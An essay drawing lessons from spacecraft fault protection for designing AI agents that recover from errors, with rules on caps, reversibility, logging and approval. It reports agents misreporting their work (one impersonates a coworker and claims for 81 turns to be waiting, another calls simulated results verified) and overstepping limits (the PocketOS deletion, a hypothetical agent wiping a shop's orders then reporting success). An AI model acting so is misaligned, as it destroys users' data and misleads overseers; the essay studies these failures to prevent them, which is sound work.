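Spacecraft engineers list the faults they expect, write a response to each and can test it before launch. Developers of AI agents can't do this, because an agent may meet any error on any system and improvise its repair. But they have advantages over spacecraft engineers, such as easy backups and people who can often answer within minutes.

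### What carries over from spacecraft

| | Spacecraft | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Mostly listed in advance | Open-ended |
| Responses | Stored commands | New commands each time |
| Reaching a person | Minutes to days | Often minutes, if someone is on duty |
| Spares | Fixed at launch | Copies of data cost little |
| Testing | Few, expensive rehearsals | Hundreds of runs on a copy |
| Undoing a mistake | Burnt fuel is gone | Backups restore data, but not a sent payment |

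Developers can give an agent some protection without a list of possible faults. NASA (2012) tells engineers to design fault protection for the failures they have identified, and also to build a "safety net" around the functions the spacecraft has to keep, whatever threatens them. Similarly, a developer can require that every customer record be kept in two places and that the agent be able to delete only one copy. This rule also protects the records against faults nobody has thought of.

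Repairs that an agent invents during a fault are a bigger problem, because nobody can test them in advance, as NEAR's team could have tested its abort script. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design for recovering online services that addresses this. AI agents diagnose the fault and propose a repair, but they can build it only from seven basic actions, and a small gatekeeper program checks each proposal before it runs. The drawback is that a rescue like INTEGRAL's, which used equipment in a way nobody had planned, would still need a person.

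Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out three further differences from conventional software. An agent writes each retry afresh, so a repeated request may look different and get past software that blocks duplicates. A stored note can be intact but wrong. Restoring the agent's state doesn't undo what it has already done to outside services.

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies. The same month, IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which includes examples from companies.

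### Treat missing or impossible data as unknown

Software should not replace a missing or out-of-range value with a usable one. Schiaparelli's software did this when it treated a saturated gyroscope's reading as exact. Wang and colleagues found something similar in published test runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating AI agents. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

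An agent's checks should therefore have three possible results: passed, failed and unknown. A time-out, an empty reply or an impossible number counts as unknown, and the agent must not delete or overwrite anything based on an unknown result.

This causes more interruptions. To limit them, the agent should try a second, more direct measurement before it stops. JPL also prefers direct measurements to calculated ones. For a database, counting the records is more direct than timing a web page load.

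### Doubt the estimate as well as the sensor

Hitomi's software used its own estimate and rejected correct star tracker readings. AI agents can likewise persist in an error despite contrary evidence in the text they are given. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its first error. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported its results as verified.

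Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had spoiled the old one.

These figures probably overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent corrected itself and succeeded. Also, people did not systematically check the AI's annotations.

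A developer can make the agent record the source of each important belief and reread that source just before a drastic action. A separate checker can also help, though it takes extra time and computing. Wang and colleagues judged that a checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs.

How well a checker works depends on what information it receives. Anthropic describes an automatic check that replaces a human approver and receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent's explanation can't influence the decision. But the check also doesn't receive the results of those commands, which may be the only evidence that a storage volume holds production data.

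### Match the response to confidence and reversibility

An agent that is unsure of its diagnosis should start with a response it can undo. Starliner's controllers recovered four thrusters because the software had only stopped using them. JPL wants responses to run in order of increasing severity. Rearranging the earlier rule, where N is the cost of a needless response and M the extra cost of a missed fault, shows how sure the software must be before each one:

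chance that the fault is real > N ÷ (N + M)

A reversible response has a smaller N, so it needs less confidence.

One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a company that sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

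The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They can't decide by an action's name alone. At PocketOS's hosting company, for example, the same deletion could be reversed when made through one route but took effect immediately through another.

Approvals take time, reversible steps need storage, and some effects cannot be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can trace and undo the consequences of a bad record, and even fewer can undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

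### Cap retries, deletions and spending, and define what happens at the cap

A cap has to come with a safe next step, which NEAR's limit on computer swaps lacked.

Without a cap, an agent can spend a long time doing nothing useful. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

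Agents that take more actions don't necessarily do better. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents that maintain running online services, and the agents repaired almost none of the faults. One took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that were never repaired. Two others took nearly 70 actions each, and almost half of those actions addressed no current fault.

*Rebooting Microreboot* allows up to three attempts to produce an acceptable repair plan. If the last attempt fails, an agent could switch to read-only access, leave all data in place and call a person. As an example of a spending limit, IMDA describes a payroll agent whose owner sets a transfer limit before each run. Secure hardware enforces the limit.

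A cap on an agent's retries should count the effects of its actions, because the agent can word the same retry differently. A person should lift the cap, in line with JPL's rule that fault protection must not resume a non-critical sequence it has stopped. The drawback is that large legitimate jobs may hit the cap before they finish.

### Give one authority control of recovery

On Lunar Trailblazer, safe mode and another response sent conflicting commands to the same solar arrays. A similar conflict can occur when an agent tries to fix an online service, because many services already have software that restarts them when they stop responding.

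One remedy is a gatekeeper that must approve every repair. The one in *Rebooting Microreboot* rejects conflicting repairs and reports to the planning agent which constraint a proposal violated. A simpler version is a lock that allows only the program holding it to change the system. All other programs may only read, raise an alarm or register an objection. The lock has to expire if its holder crashes, because otherwise no program could make repairs.

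Urgent repairs may have to wait for the gatekeeper, and a bug in it can block every repair at once.

### Recheck the safe state after every change

A correction sent to the wrong memory address ruined Mars Global Surveyor's safe mode five months before the spacecraft needed it. For an agent, a safe state usually means read-only access, intact backups and a working channel for instructions.

NASA wants designers to show that the fault that triggers safe mode can't also compromise it. A backup on the same disk as the database doesn't meet this standard, because a disk failure could destroy both. After any change to the database's layout, permissions or backup location, a program should restore the newest backup on a separate machine and compare it with the original. This takes computing time and creates another copy of data that may be sensitive.

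### Make good repairs persist

Trailblazer's restarts brought back the wrong array setting because the team had corrected only the temporary copy. An agent makes the same mistake if it fixes a running server but not the file the server loads at startup. After changing the file, the agent should restart a copy of the server to see whether the fix survives.

If an agent restores its files to an earlier state but keeps its notes, some of the notes become false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates facts about the abandoned attempt from general knowledge. The note "the new folder exists" has to be deleted when the rollback removes the folder, but "this command can fail without an error message" is still useful. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts.

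Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't fix a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

The cost of persistence is that bad repairs persist too, so the agent should keep the previous version.

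### Keep the link to people and the record of events

NEAR's low-voltage protection switched off the data recorder and erased the evidence that investigators needed. JPL's practice prohibits a response from overwriting diagnostic data and recommends recording how close each monitor has come to its limit. The equivalent for an agent is a log of near misses, such as deletions that a cap blocked.

Software outside the agent should write this log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this separation, along with having a person review any request to delete logs and barring agents from changing their own privileges. IMDA advises denying an action if it needs approval and nobody is reachable.

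Developers also try to build respect for oversight into the model itself. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that being "broadly safe" includes not undermining human oversight. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system over instructions in a prompt, especially for high-risk actions. The PocketOS and Replit incidents support that preference.

Complete logs are bulky and may contain passwords or personal data. Frequent approval requests also wear people out, so IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests, although a low rejection rate could mean the agent rarely proposes bad actions.

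### Test recovery in the real configuration

Nobody ran Hitomi's final thruster settings through a simulator before uploading them. Agents are much easier to test than spacecraft. A developer can copy a system, break it on purpose with time-outs, a full disk or a half-finished change, and check whether the agent recovers, repeating the test hundreds of times. Three hundred clean recoveries in a row would make a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely.

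Success in one scenario proves little about another. IMDA recommends varied test data, repeated runs and a test environment as close as possible to the real one. That environment should have the same tools, backups and types of permission as the live system, but it should not contain a working key to that system, such as the key PocketOS's agent found.

Realistic copies for testing take money and time to build. NASA advises planning test equipment early and building more than seems necessary, because projects end up using the extra.

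### How the rules compare with existing guidance

The spacecraft guidance in this table comes from NASA and JPL, and the agent guidance comes from the two government guides. Each cell gives the closest match.

| Rule | Spacecraft guidance | Agent guidance | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing data as unknown | Check that readings are reasonable | Stop and escalate when uncertain | Failures observed |
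| Doubt the estimate | Prefer direct measurements | Check critical outputs against several sources | Contrary evidence unused in most failed runs studied |
| Match response to confidence and reversibility | Increase severity step by step | Require approval for irreversible actions | Several incidents |
| Cap actions | Don't resume stopped sequences | Limit rates and flag repeated calls | Endless waiting and useless actions observed |
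| One authority | Prevent responses from interfering | Separate roles and define control flows | Mostly analogy |
| Recheck the safe state | Keep the original fault from compromising it | Review changes to models and tools | Mostly analogy |
| Make repairs persist | Preserve critical memory | Keep versions and a way back | Mostly analogy |
| Keep the link and record | Stay commandable and save diagnostic data | Keep logs that agents can't alter | Mostly analogy |
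| Test recovery | Test on the flight spacecraft | Test repeatedly in realistic conditions | Mostly analogy |

Guidance for spacecraft and AI agents differs most on when to stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that agents should stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain, and that organisations should put reversibility ahead of efficiency. JPL makes an exception for critical events, which the spacecraft has to complete. NASA's software standards require fault detection, isolation and recovery, while the two guides for agents only make recommendations.

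AI companies already have some similar rules. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, has read-only access by default and must ask before changing code or systems. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks. This permission is a stored setting, like NEAR's acceleration limit, and someone should review it when the system around it changes.

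OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, aims to reduce the impact of errors by having models control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The PocketOS agent filled in a missing detail when it guessed that a volume was only for tests. An agent can therefore reasonably fill in details for reversible steps, but it should look them up before deleting anything.

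The American standards body NIST launched its programme later, in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes a request for comments, due by 9 March, on topics including human supervision, escalation and logging.

The evidence that these failures happen is stronger than the evidence that the rules prevent them. Wang and colleagues read the records to estimate which controls would have helped, but didn't rerun the agents with those controls. In 92 of their runs, the agents changed no shared or outside system, so the study can't show how well anyone could undo real damage.

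Isolation has some experimental support. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a pilot test of agents that configure computer networks. The network kept customers separate, which limited the damage an agent could do through any of the interfaces. But each interface had only four trials with faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliable online services, found that the evidence for practices such as rollback and checking an agent's actions against the live system comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

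### A failed health check after a database change

In a hypothetical example, an online shop takes 100 orders an hour and backs up its database every night at 02:00. The backup is on the same volume as the database. At 14:00, an agent moves customers' delivery addresses into a new table. From 14:05 to 14:13, the database builds an index, which will speed up later searches but slows everything else during the build. A health check sends the database a simple request every ten seconds and reports a failure if it gets no answer within two seconds.

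A naive repair could go like this:

1. At 14:05 the health check times out. The agent assumes that its change has damaged the database.
2. It repeats the check three times. All three fail because the index is still building.
3. At 14:07 it restores the nightly backup over the live database, which erases about 1,200 orders.
4. The shop's software looks for the new table, which the backup doesn't contain. The health check now fails for a real reason.
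5. The agent concludes that the backup is damaged too. It deletes the volume, including the backup, and creates an empty database with the new table.
6. The empty database answers immediately. The health check passes, and the agent reports a successful repair.

The shop has lost all its orders because of a slow reply.

Under the rules, the agent prepares before it changes anything. At 13:55 it copies the database to separate storage where it can't delete files, restores the copy on a test machine to make sure it works, and notes that there are 480,000 orders. It also takes the recovery lock. Then the same events follow:

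1. At 14:05 the health check times out. The agent records the state of the database as unknown.
2. Using read-only commands, it counts the orders and lists the running tasks. All the orders are there, and an index is building.
3. It tests this explanation. If the database is only busy, the number of orders should keep rising and replies should speed up once the index is finished. It tells the engineer on duty and changes nothing. The lock stops other software from restarting the database during the build.
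4. At 14:13 the index is finished and the replies are fast again. The health check passes for a full minute, and the database holds about 480,030 orders, as expected after 18 minutes.
5. The agent releases the lock and reports that the two-second limit is too short while an index is building. The engineer approves a longer limit for those periods, and the agent saves it in the permanent settings.

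The agent would also have had options if the database had really been damaged. Suppose that waiting ten minutes with a damaged database costs 17 orders, so M is 17. The confidence needed to restore a backup at 14:07 then depends on the backup:

| Response | Orders lost if the database is healthy | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with the 02:00 backup | 1,200 | 98.6% |
| Overwrite with the 13:55 copy | 20 | 54% |
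| Restore the 13:55 copy beside the live database | 0 | Almost none |

The agent needs little confidence to restore a copy beside the live database, because doing so destroys nothing. It can then compare the two databases, copy over any missing recent orders, and ask the engineer before switching the shop to the restored one. If the damage were spreading, waiting would do more harm than losing 17 orders, and the agent should act sooner.

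### When the rules conflict

Pausing is not always safe. Suppose the health check had failed at 14:03, with 60% of the addresses moved and the shop unable to take orders until the move was finished. Finishing would take four more minutes and lose the shop about 7 orders, while stopping to wait half an hour for an engineer would lose it 50. But if a disk was failing, continuing could damage the remaining addresses.

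The shop's developers should decide this before the change begins, just as NASA engineers list critical events in advance. Many databases can run a change as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so stopping partway undoes it. If that isn't possible, the agent can copy the addresses to a new table and keep the originals until the new table has proved reliable. The agent can then stop at any point, and only deleting the old addresses needs approval.

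Some changes can't be stopped safely partway through. An agent that stops halfway through replacing a company's passwords may lock out itself and the people who could help. The agent has to get approval for such a change before the first step, while waiting is still harmless. The approval should state when to finish the change and when to undo it.

Caps can also leave a job unfinished. If an agent may delete at most 100 records and a clean-up needs 150 deletions, it will stop two-thirds of the way through. The agent should therefore count the planned deletions first, and ask before starting if they exceed the cap.

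Denying every action when nobody answers can also do harm, for example if someone is stealing customer data at three in the morning. NASA's handbook distinguishes a failure response, which regains control, from a recovery, which restores lost functions. Developers could let an agent carry out a few reversible responses alone, such as disconnecting a server, and leave recovery to people. Even disconnecting a server can be dangerous if a hospital depends on it, so each system needs its own list of permitted responses.

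Saving a repair permanently makes it harder to undo. If an agent knows when the next restart is due, it can do what STEREO-A's operators did and save only the urgent change immediately. If it doesn't know and the old setting would be dangerous, it should save the repair immediately and tell a person that the new setting is still unproven.
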